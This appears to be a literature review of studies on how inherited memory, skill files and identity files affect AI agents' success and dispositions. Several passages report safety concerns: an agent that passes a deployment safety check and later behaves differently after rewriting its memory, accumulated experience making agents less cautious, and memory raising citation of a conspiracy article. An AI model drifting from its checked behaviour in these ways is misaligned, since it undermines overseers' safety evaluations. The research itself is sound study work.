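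A lineage usually can't compare its work with the correct answer, so the last row of the table is unattainable in many jobs. In driving, relying on a model's approval instead left the agent worse off than adding no new records. On network attacks, deleting records that had led to bad results raised success from 63.3% to 67.7% when correct answers guided the choice, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model guided it.

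Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty rule, records the result and relearns the fault from its own record. They propose keeping only logs and outcomes, and writing fresh guidance for each task. This design succeeded more often overall than the other memory designs they tested, and used the fewest model calls on average.

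### Which rates are comparable

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so a reader can't compare them to find out how often agents ignore or misread files.

| Study | Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Park | 13% and 38% appropriate use | All runs in which each of two models retrieved a skill |
| Cho and Park | 68% ignored, 9% misapplied | Tasks that the same two models broke |
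| Dantanarayana and colleagues | 26% to 54% adherence | Requirements in 11 strict skills, with penalties for wrong order |
| Han, Xu and colleagues | 30% to 64% compliance | Required actions, in runs that opened the skill |
| Lee, Choi and colleagues | 52% acted on a note | Failures on tasks the agent had solved three times without memory |

Comparisons within a study are the safest. Readers can compare Han, Xu and colleagues' compliance rates across models and harnesses, with the caveat that each agent chose which skills to open. Readers can also compare SIGIL's adherence rates across its four models, because every model had the same tasks.

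SIGIL and Skill-Use both measure how much of a procedure an agent carries out, and their ranges overlap. Together they support a rough estimate that recent agents carry out about half of what a written skill requires. The estimate can't be more exact because the two used different models and skills, and only SIGIL counts a step as failed if it is done out of order.

Cho and Park's 68% and Lee, Choi and colleagues' 52% don't necessarily conflict, although the first suggests that agents neglect files and the second that they trust them too much. Both are percentages of failures, not of all runs. The models in the first study were older and had general advice for short problems, while the agents in the second had lessons about the environment they were working in. The 48% of failures in the second study that had no link to memory also include both ignored notes and bad luck.

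None of these rates measures how often agents correctly override a file. Cho and Park give the same label to an agent that rejects a bad skill and one that ignores a good skill, and the compliance scores count any departure as a failure. To measure good judgment, researchers would need to give agents files with known errors and count how often the agents reject the errors while following the rest.

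## Why an entry helps some tasks and successors and harms others

If an agent does no better with a library of a hundred entries than without it, the entries may all be useless, or some may help while others do harm. The same entry may also help on one task and hurt on another. Comparing the whole library with no library can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to estimate the effect of each entry.

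Removing one entry at a time and rerunning the tasks misses the effect of entries that duplicate each other. If two rules both require the agent to read every page of a list, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both might cause failures.

### Hiding entries at random

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ASSAY, a method that hides many entries at once. The entries are skills, short written rules that an agent drew from earlier attempts. The harness normally puts the whole library of skills in the prompt. ASSAY instead uses a random subset, called a mask, that includes each skill with a probability of 0.4. The agent attempts the same 15 tasks with each of 12 masks, for a total of 180 runs. A typical skill appears in about five masks.

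The score of skill j on task i is the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it:

C(j, i) = (successes on i with j) / n₊ − (successes on i without j) / n₋

Here n₊ is the number of masks that include the skill and n₋ is the number that omit it. Because ASSAY includes each skill independently, the other skills are equally common in both groups on average, so they don't bias the comparison.

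Each attempt counts as 1 or 0, and the variance of such a result can't exceed 1/4. The variance of the score therefore has an upper limit:

Var(C) ≤ ¼ × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

One of the rules concerns Venmo, a payment app. It requires the agent to check that each name in a note matches exactly one contact before it requests money. Suppose that 6 of the 12 masks include this rule, with these results on two tasks:

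| Task | Passes with the rule | Passes without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling shared expenses | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | +0.50 |
| A job in a single app | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | −0.67 |

The variance of each score is at most ¼ × (1/6 + 1/6) = 1/12, so its standard deviation is at most 0.29. Reversing the outcome of one attempt would have changed the score by 0.17.

The pass counts are invented, but the two scores are the highest and lowest the rule got when Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.1 on AppWorld. The researchers suggest that the rule caught ambiguous names when the agent was settling shared expenses, but made the agent look up irrelevant contacts in single-app jobs. The rule's average score over all 15 tasks was −0.03, so anyone who saw only the average would think it did almost nothing.

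The scores measure the effect of adding a skill to a random 40% of the library, but in normal use the agent has nearly all of the library. A rule that duplicates another will look more useful in the experiment than it is in practice, because the other rule is missing from most of the random subsets.

### Gains and losses within one library

The same kind of cancellation can happen across a whole library. GPT-5.1 built a library of 103 skills with ACE, an earlier method for collecting lessons from attempts. The library raised its success rate from 61.9% to 67.3% on AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks, but lowered it from 52.5% to 49.9% on 417 harder tasks.

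| Difficulty level within the harder set | No library | Learned library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 (hardest) | 48.2% | 43.1% |

These percentages correspond to 8 more successes at level 1 and 19 fewer at the other two levels, a net loss of 11 tasks. Each arm was run only once, so noise could account for a loss of that size. The gain on the standard tasks is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies a starting score of 65.5% rather than 61.9%, which would reduce the gain to 1.8 points.

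The library DeepSeek-V3 built for itself with the same method raised its score on the harder tasks by 16.1 points. A method for writing lessons can therefore work well for one model and badly for another, even when each model writes its own lessons.

For each new task, ASSAY finds the 8 most similar measured tasks, averages each skill's scores over them, and hides any skill whose average is below −0.10. In one of the harder tasks, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a small countertop. It ignored the size limit when it had no skills, and failed again with the full skill library. It succeeded after ASSAY hid two skills, one about checking music playback on Spotify and one about checking the responses to repeated actions.

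The next table shows what each part of the method added for GPT-5.1 on the standard tasks.

| Version | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 61.9% | – |
| Five templates written by people | 67.9% | +6.0 pp |
| Templates and a reorganized library | 69.9% | +2.0 pp |
| The same, with skills hidden task by task | 77.4% | +7.5 pp |

To reorganize the library, a model splits some skills with mixed scores into two versions with explicit conditions. For example, it split a rule about reading every page of a list. One version keeps the rule for tasks that involve comparing products, and the other advises against this when the agent already knows which item to buy. ASSAY also removes skills whose average score is close to zero.

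Hiding skills task by task added the most, about 13 more successes out of 168. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 66.4% with the full method and 49.9% with the original library, but some of that gain probably came from the human-written templates. All seven models did better on AppWorld with the full method than with no skills, by 4.3 to 22.6 points. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing.

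### How much of the variation is noise

Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills had scores that differed by more than 0.40 between their best and worst tasks. They take this as evidence that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But their own statistical check shows that a skill with no effect would exceed this threshold almost every time.

The gap between the contact rule's best and worst scores was 1.17. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing each task, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 1.0 across 15 tasks. The real noise is smaller, because the agent always passes or always fails some tasks. But the rule is an example picked from 103 skills, and chance tends to contribute most to the most striking examples.

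With 12 masks, the experiment has only a 38.5% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 on one task. Using 30 masks would raise that chance to 80% but increase the number of runs from 180 to 450. Using 50 would raise it to 98% but require 750 runs.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The skills that ASSAY hides score much lower than the ones it keeps, but ASSAY hides them because of their low scores. When the researchers resampled the masks, about 70% of scores kept the same sign. They compare this with 50% for chance, but even pure noise would keep its sign about 75% of the time, because resampling starts from the scores already observed. Only 4.2% of the decisions to hide a skill held up at the 95% confidence level.

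Results on new tasks are more convincing. Hiding the lowest-scoring skills raised success by 7.5 points, while hiding the highest-scoring ones lowered it by 4.7. We would not expect this difference if the scores were only noise, so they seem to contain some information about which skills suit which tasks, even though a single skill's score on a single task is unreliable.

### Entries that the search never returns

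ASSAY loads every included skill into the prompt, whereas a search of a large memory store loads only a few entries. If the search never returns an entry, adding or deleting it has no measured effect, however useful the entry would have been if loaded.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product:

effect of storing an entry = P(the search returns it) × effect once it is in the context

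One study examined LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two sets of questions about long conversations in which annotations identify the memories needed for each answer. The search never returned 54% of the needed memories in LongMemEval and 67% in LoCoMo. The study estimated the effects of memories by adding them to the store and removing them, but more than half of these changes left the context exactly the same. Deleting the memories with the lowest estimated effects would have removed needed ones about as often as random deletion.

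One way to estimate a memory's effect is to fill a few of the context's six places with memories drawn at random from a pool of candidates. With 90 trials, two random places per trial and 32 candidates, each candidate appears five or six times. Comparing answers with and without a candidate then shows roughly how much it changes them, even if the search never retrieves it.

The researchers measured how often a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one, where guessing would give 50%. On LongMemEval, randomizing the context raised this rate from 54% to 66%. Averaging scores across questions causes part of the remaining error. On LoCoMo, where most needed memories mattered for only one question in thirty, the rate was 78% when the researchers scored memories separately for each question, but 58% when they averaged the scores.

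Even the separate scores didn't help the researchers decide which memories to keep. None of the ways they combined scores from past questions had a correlation above 0.10 with a memory's usefulness on new questions. They had also put the needed memories into the candidate pool themselves. When they tried three practical ways of choosing a pool, all three missed nearly all of those memories.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simpler test. The model answers a question with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The method keeps the memory if it improves the answer and the altered copy doesn't do better. This test doesn't depend on which memories happen to appear in the context, but scoring the answers requires knowing the correct one. The implementation also used labels that identified harmful memories. The test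 can therefore measure how a memory affected the answer to a known question, but an agent facing a new question has neither the correct answer nor the labels.

Testing memories one at a time can also undervalue those that work only together. Behnam and Wang found that about 20% of LongMemEval answers were correct when the context held only some of the needed memories, compared with 73% when it held all of them. If a question needs two memories, each may look useless when tested alone. Random masks handle this better because some include both.

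Deleting entries that show no benefit is risky for a lineage of agents. Such an entry may have had no effect, its benefits and harms may have canceled out, or no successor may have loaded it.

### The same skill in another harness

A skill's effect could also depend on the successor. When Han and colleagues moved Kimi K2.6 between Codex and Claude Code, the effects of 40 of the 98 skills reversed.

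Noise could produce nearly all of these reversals. Of the 49 skills with the highest overall averages, 42 had a nonzero change in both harnesses after rounding. If no skill had any effect, each of those 42 would have an even chance of changing sign between harnesses. That would give 21 reversals on average, and there were 22.

The effects of the skills were also almost uncorrelated between combinations of model and harness, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21. For example, a skill for the statistics library statsmodels lowered Kimi's score by 18.6 points in Codex but raised it by 26.5 points in Claude Code, though neither change was statistically significant. Each combination may respond differently to the same skill, or noise may hide effects they share. With only one run per arm, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

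A few of the larger effects held across all four combinations. The Viper skill raised scores by 10 to 22 points in each, and the asyncio skill did harm in each. The clearest sign of a real difference between combinations is that the Vitest skill consistently helped only the combination that had often failed to install the testing software.

To show that a skill works differently in two harnesses, researchers need to test the difference between its effects. That difference has about twice the variance of either effect, so it takes about twice as many runs to measure with the same precision.

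In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) compared three harnesses on turning a visual design into a working website, a job with no single right answer. They ran three tasks with and without a SKILL.md written by experienced engineers, and AI judges scored the work process from 1 to 5.

| Harness and model | Pairs of runs | Without the skill | With the skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.93 | +0.87 |
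| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3.23 | 3.38 | +0.15 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2.78 | 2.83 | +0.05 |

Codex gained most on checking its own build, where its score rose from 1.00 to 2.67. Gemini CLI already did this fairly well without the skill, so it had less to gain. Gupta and Chandwani acknowledge that the results are only suggestive, with seven pairs in total. Each harness also ran a different model. The judges scored agents on steps that the skill prescribes, which favors the runs that had it.

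### Stronger and weaker successors

A weak model has more room to improve than a strong one, but it may be less able to use a skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, gave seven models skills for 607 tasks from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench. The harness put the full text of the skills in the context. Every model improved a little on average, and the gains were not clearly related to model strength.

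They then selected 103 tasks where skills helped strong models by at least 10 points and by at least 10 points more than they helped weak models. On these tasks, the two strongest models gained 29.2 points on average and the three weakest gained 1.2. The selection rule guarantees a gap, so these figures apply only to the selected tasks. Because each model ran once per condition, the rule also favored tasks where strong models got lucky with the skill or weak models got unlucky.

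A later run gives some idea of how much this mattered. Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest model, first averaged 2.9% with the skills, 8.8 points below its score without them. When Yang and colleagues reran it with the same skills, it averaged 10.4%, which would reduce the loss to about 1 point. A change in the hosted model could also have contributed to the higher score. The other two weak models scored about the same in both runs.

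In 86% of the runs that weak models failed despite having the skill, they had violated one of its stated requirements, according to the logs. On one planning task, the skill described functions for loading a problem and saving a plan, but these functions didn't exist as tools. Gemma worked out a plan by hand and finished without saving it. Kimi K3, a stronger model, rewrote the skill to name the file-writing tool and require a check that the plan was on disk. Gemma then passed.

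Kimi rewrote the skills for all 103 tasks without seeing any logs, using a guide to how weak models usually fail. The three weak models' average rose from 29.4% to 38.7%, though the gain is only about 7 points if the later run is the baseline. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves under the same conditions, their average fell to 27.1%. A weaker successor may benefit from an inherited file only after a stronger model has adapted the wording.

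In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt a series of tasks while another read its logs and updated its skills and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories. Models of intermediate ability gained most from these updates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require outside tools, GPT-OSS-120B gained most, at 7.0 points.

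Opus had little room to improve, while Qwen3-32B had plenty but loaded the skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. Qwen3-32B also followed the skills less closely as a run went on. The need to load skills may help explain why these results differ from those of Yang and colleagues, whose models always had the text in context. Each gain is the best of three results with different writers, so the gains are all somewhat too high.

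### Memory written by another model

When a lineage changes models but keeps its files, the new model inherits text that suited its predecessor and might do better with notes of its own.

Lin and colleagues also kept the successors the same and varied the writer, the model that updated their files. Averaged over three successors, the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and no writer was best on all of them. On SkillsBench, files from the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for files from Opus 4.6. On a data-processing task, both writers found and added the same missing step. The choice of writer therefore made little difference, but every writer worked from the successor's own logs, so the experiment did not test whether one model can use another's experience.

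Experiments that transfer memory between models mostly find that it helps. Kim and colleagues report that programming agents benefited from another model's memories, though less than from their own. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) tested memory system designs on web browsing tasks, after a search procedure had tuned each design to a particular model. Every model did better with a design tuned to another model than with no memory, and best with the design tuned to itself. Some of the advantage of a model's own design is to be expected, since the procedure chose that design for how well it worked with that model.

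The writer's ability can outweigh this advantage. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about images. Memories from other models raised its scores by 1.36 points on one benchmark and 1.33 on another, and it did better with them than with its own. Larger models did about as well with other models' memories as with their own, or slightly worse. In ExpeL (2023), GPT-3.5 also did better with GPT-4's insights than with its own.

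An entry's effect can also depend on the material it is applied to. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives a model written rules for correcting speech transcripts. Rules from a MiniMax model helped Claude. Claude's own rules helped it more on ATIS, a set of spoken questions about air travel, but led it to correct too much on recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text. The MiniMax rules mostly encouraged restraint, which may be why another model could use them.

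A shared library can also compete with an agent's own notes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini on 290 programming tasks to compare ReasoningBank with Agent KB, which pools experience from many kinds of task. The counts below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Memory supplied | Number of memories | Tasks solved (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 174 |
| ReasoningBank | 97 | 179 |
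| Agent KB | 5,899 | 182 |
| Kim and colleagues' insights from other benchmarks | 431 | 187 |

Agent KB had about sixty times as many memories as ReasoningBank and solved three more tasks. A three-task difference could easily be noise. The systems also store different kinds of notes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using somebody else's experience.

Changing an agent's tasks may make its memory less useful than changing its model would. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) examined whether memory helps agents recognize questions they can't answer. The benefits transferred much more reliably between models than between datasets. The study also separated the advice in the memory from the steps that agents took because of it. Agents given the advice alongside a log recorded without memory usually kept some of the gain. Agents given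 only a log recorded with memory often did worse than agents with no memory. If this holds more widely, a lineage that switches models should keep its written advice, but test it again when the tasks change.

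## How inherited memory changes dispositions and values

Many of an agent's choices have no correct answer, such as which newspapers to cite, how bluntly to disagree, and whether to act on incomplete information or ask first. A disposition is a stable tendency to make such choices in a particular way. Researchers measure it by recording what the agent chooses.

### Facts about the user

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how much one or two remembered sentences change the sources an agent cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

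Before each question, the harness inserted either nothing or one of nine short memories about the user. Each combination of model, question and memory condition ran ten times, for 3,000 runs in total. Every run with a memory had a matching run without one, in which the articles appeared in the same order.

The placebo memory was "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect on any outcome. One outcome was whether a named publisher appeared among the first three articles cited. Another was the political balance of those articles:

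balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

The balance runs from −1 to +1, and without any memory all six models leaned left, at −0.10 to −0.36.

| Memory about the user | Outcome | Change from no memory | Change from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three | +33.0 pp | +35.7 pp |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher in first three | +32.7 pp | +35.0 pp |
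| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three | +39.0 pp | +36.7 pp |
| Is a Republican | Balance | +0.125 | +0.110 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.052 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance | +0.123 | +0.115 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Conspiracy article cited anywhere | +6.3 pp | +6.3 pp |

The effects of about 35 points all come from memories that name a publisher, such as "The user likes to read Reuters." GPT-6 Luna put the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the memory mainly moved the preferred publisher up their lists.

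A memory like this is close to an instruction, and an agent that acts on it is following the user's stated preference. The user's politics had a much smaller effect. A change of 0.125 is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Hagar also tested two occupations whose members each tend to favor one party, college professor and real estate broker. Neither memory had a significant effect, and both estimates were slightly left-leaning, so there was no sign that the agents guessed the user's politics from a job.

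The placebo appears to have more effect in individual models than on average. The houseplant memory moved Claude Opus 5.5's balance 0.133 to the right, further than the memory that the user was a Republican (0.073). With six models and five outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two such results, and Hagar reports two. The averages over all six models are therefore more reliable than any single model's figures, but they cover only five questions about one election.

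### Notes that become habits

Hagar wrote the memories in that experiment, whereas *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote their own. Thirteen copies of the same agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, ran for 30 hours each on identical simulated islands with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and were given no task. Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and restored the island, so only the agent's files could carry what it had learned into the next hour.

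The agents started with the same files but developed different habits. Agent 12 used the cubes to draw a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it read its list of earlier drawings and chose a shape that wasn't on it, such as an anchor or a butterfly. It was the only agent that never wrote down how to jump onto the raised platforms, and it never stood on one.

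To test whether notes cause differences like these, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one idea from the files of each of three agents. They compared each edited agent with an intact copy on four set tasks, with five one-hour runs per task. When agent 2's notes on a technique for making extra blocks were erased, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

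The other two edits changed which method the agent preferred. Agent 7's notes included the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. With that belief erased, it built significantly taller towers. Agent 1's notes included a technique for throwing a block in mid-jump, which sends it much higher. Without this note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point. But it got more objects up there in a separate task, apparently because it stopped favoring throws and went back to the slower method of carrying and placing them.

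These agents inherited their own experience, so the result is directly relevant to lineages. However, it covers only three hand-picked agents and their preferences about methods, which are close to task knowledge. Agent 12's list of drawings probably kept its habit going, but the experiment doesn't show that because nobody erased the list to check.

### Swapping memory and persona

An agent's notes usually fit its persona, the fixed description of who it is. To separate the effects of memory and persona, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped memories between agents with very different personas in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran simulated worlds in which 50 agents, all using the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, posted, sent private messages and joined group chats without any assigned goal. Each agent had its own persona and wrote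 its own memory. In one world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

At regular checkpoints they saved a copy of each agent, so they could test the copies without disturbing the world. In some copies, they replaced the persona or the memory with another agent's. Each copy then completed 40 tasks that produced 105 measurements of personality and behavior. Alisch and colleagues put the measurements on a common scale and calculated how far each copy was from the average ordinary agent:

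score = (distance from x to c) / (distance from a to c)

Here x is the copy's set of 105 measurements, c is the average for ordinary agents, and a is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. A score of 0 means the copy is average, and 1 means it is as far from average as a.

In the first pair, an ordinary agent with the authoritarian agent's memory scored 0.66, and the authoritarian agent with the ordinary agent's memory scored 0.64. Those figures don't mean that the hybrids went two thirds of the way from one character to the other. A typical ordinary agent isn't at 0, because each one differs somewhat from the average, and the authoritarian agent is usually below 1. A follow-up with 20 ordinary agents gives all four combinations:

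| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary persona** | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| **Authoritarian persona** | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Unaltered ordinary and authoritarian agents differ by 0.711. Giving ordinary agents the authoritarian memory closed 59% of that gap, since (0.604 − 0.187) / 0.711 ≈ 0.59. Giving the authoritarian persona to agents with ordinary memories closed 53%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02), but all 20 used the same authoritarian agent, and a different one could reverse this small difference.

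This experiment confounds memory with persona, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memory in character. Its persona influenced what happened to it, which events it recorded and how it described them. An ordinary agent that loads this memory therefore also gets some of the authoritarian persona. The experiment shows that the text of a memory can change an agent's character, but not that the same events would change it if a neutral writer had recorded them. This may matter little for a lineage, since successors also inherit notes in their predecessors' words.

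Another limitation is that the score measures distance from the average in any direction, so an agent that behaved oddly because its memory contradicted its persona would score high even if it weren't authoritarian. When Alisch and colleagues plotted the two main dimensions of the results, the hybrids fell between the two groups, which makes this explanation less likely. Giving ordinary agents the memories of other ordinary agents would show how much any unfamiliar memory moves the score.

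Alisch and colleagues also restarted a world after swapping two agents' states, this time moving the full conversation history along with the memory. The authoritarian agent had gone silent by then. An ordinary agent given its state took no actions in 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of the ordinary agent took 49. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's state, took 4 actions, up from none.

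The inherited material appears to determine the model's behavior almost completely, but the conversation history may explain much of this effect. A model with a long record of inaction in its context tends to remain inactive. Successors in most lineages start with a fresh context and inherit only files, so the tests that swapped only memory are closer to their situation.

A swap between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, avoids the problem of a silent donor. With Leonard's state, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to other agents, more than a third of them to Leonard's old contacts. She sent 53 in a run without the swap. Leonard's closest contact, Mary, stopped writing to him and sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn instead.

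The next table averages the live restarts. On its scale, 0 means the agent behaved as it would have without a swap, and 1 means it behaved like the donor.

| Behavior | Memory and history swapped (4 agents) | Persona swapped (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between private messages and posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of its reasoning before it acted | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Personality traits expressed in its text | 0.53 | −0.05 |
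| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

There were too few agents for the exact values to mean much, but the persona barely influenced how they communicated once they had a long history to continue.

### When identity files matter more

Alisch and colleagues found that memory mattered about as much as persona. In the week-long experiment on Moltbook, Wilson and colleagues found that the identity file, SOUL.md, mattered far more. Average post length differed by up to a factor of 28 between SOUL.md files, but only 2.3 between models. An agent with an argumentative SOUL.md used phrases such as "however" and "I disagree" 33 times per 100 sentences, about three times the default agent's rate.

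Four more agents covered every combination of memory and autonomy. Two could post freely, and two had to check each action first. In each pair, one agent kept its memory files and the other had them wiped every session.

| | Words, memory kept | Words, memory wiped | Communities, memory kept | Communities, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 89 | 66 | 8 | 5 |
| Low autonomy | 85 | 93 | 4 | 11 |

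Wiping memory made the high-autonomy agent visit fewer communities and the low-autonomy agent visit more. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the low-autonomy agent explored widely because it had no memory of favorite communities, but by that reasoning the high-autonomy agent should have explored more too. Each condition had only one agent, so ordinary variation between agents could explain both changes. OpenClaw also kept a continuing session for each agent, so the agents without memory files may still have had earlier posts in their context.

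The two studies also varied memory in different ways. Wilson and colleagues compared giving an agent its own memory with giving it none. The notes a default agent writes about its week are unlikely to give it a different character. Alisch and colleagues supplied the memory of an agent chosen for its extreme character. Only the default agent and the agents in the personality experiment received the Moltbook prompts to act on SOUL.md. The agents in the memory experiment had to follow the operating rules in AGENTS.md instead.

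Removing an identity file would be another useful test. Cloos and colleagues' island agents had a SOUL.md that described them as curious and easily bored, and the researchers ran five more agents without it. They also shortened the system prompt for those agents, so any difference in behavior could be due to either change. They counted activities using a fixed list of labels, which could miss changes in how an agent carried out an activity.

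Memory can also change agents' values indirectly if they can edit their identity files. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on a grid where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a permanent copy of its original identity and a second copy that it could revise. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, the harness showed it both copies and some of those memories, and prompted it to say whether it had changed.

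Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their files. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". In a separate set of runs, more frequent reflection led more agents to revise their files. Five of 25 agents did so when reflection required relatively few memories, and one did when it required many more.

These are changes in what the agents wrote about themselves, and their actions may not have changed to match. In one run, an agent named Hale revised its identity five times without completing a single trade. The prompt's request for a comparison with the original may also have encouraged revision. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training could explain why some ruthless characters added limits that protected others. To check this, they would need to test agents without assigned personas.

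### Restoring the original identity file

Because an identity file is easy to read and restore, an owner who dislikes how an agent has changed might put the old version back. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this undoes the change when the agent keeps its memory.

The original self-description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, while the edited one asked for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was active, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory unchanged. GPT-4.1 mini answered five questions about risky decisions at work, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

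| Self-description and memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures how much of the change survived as a ratio:

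(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the decisive style remained. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 94%, so restoring the file hardly helped there at all.

The effect is large, but the experiment is very small. All the averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each of five tasks received one whole-number score. If so, the table rests on 20 answers, and there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary if the agent answered again. Every score also depends on one judge from the same model family as the agent. The judge presumably had to see the current self-description to rate how well an answer fit it, and this could have influenced its other ratings.

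The restored agent may simply have been doing what its users had asked for, since its memory recorded that they wanted quick, confident answers. Adding a condition in which an agent with the original description met the same users from the start would show whether the period under the edited description mattered at all.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten security questions three times under each of the four conditions, for 240 answers in total. The memory was now a set of 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks. Instead of the judge, a separate program measured how far each answer was in meaning from the matching answer in the original condition.

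| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The restored agents were about as far from the original as agents that still had the edited description and no memory. Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the context might have had the same effect. The original condition gets a distance of zero because Tallam compares each answer with itself, but two answers from the same unchanged agent would also differ. Without knowing by how much, nobody can tell how much of the 0.149 distance reflects a real change rather than run-to-run noise.

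Answer length is better evidence. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the original condition but only 575 after Tallam restored the description and kept the memory. The model probably copied the style of the stored answers, which were short. Old notes can therefore change how an agent writes even when their subject is irrelevant. A one-sentence placebo about a houseplant would not reveal this effect.

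### Caution and exposure to misinformation

A shift towards quick, confident answers is a safety concern when an agent must decide whether to approve a suspicious payment. Alisch and colleagues raise a broader worry, which they did not test, that an agent could pass a safety check at deployment and behave differently after rewriting enough of its memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' finding that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe is consistent with this worry. A direct test would count how often an agent refuses the same harmful requests before it accumulates memory, after it does, and with a placebo memory of equal length.

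One memory in Hagar's experiment described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers that cited the conspiracy article by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Cited the article, no memory | Cited the article, distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
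| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| Three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

Only the change in Opus 5.5 was statistically significant on its own. The OpenAI models cited about three articles per answer, compared with about seven for the Claude models, so they had fewer chances to include the tenth article. The count also includes answers that cited the article to criticize it. An agent that remembers a user's suspicions might bring up a false claim to correct it, and distinguishing that from spreading the claim would require reading how each answer used the source.

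## The share of behavioral variance that stored state explains

A file can raise an agent's success rate a great deal and still explain little of the variation between individual runs. On *SkillsBench*, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With equal numbers of runs in each arm, the overall pass rate is 42.2%, and each arm lies 8.3 points from it. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance between the arms is

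0.083² ≈ 0.0069

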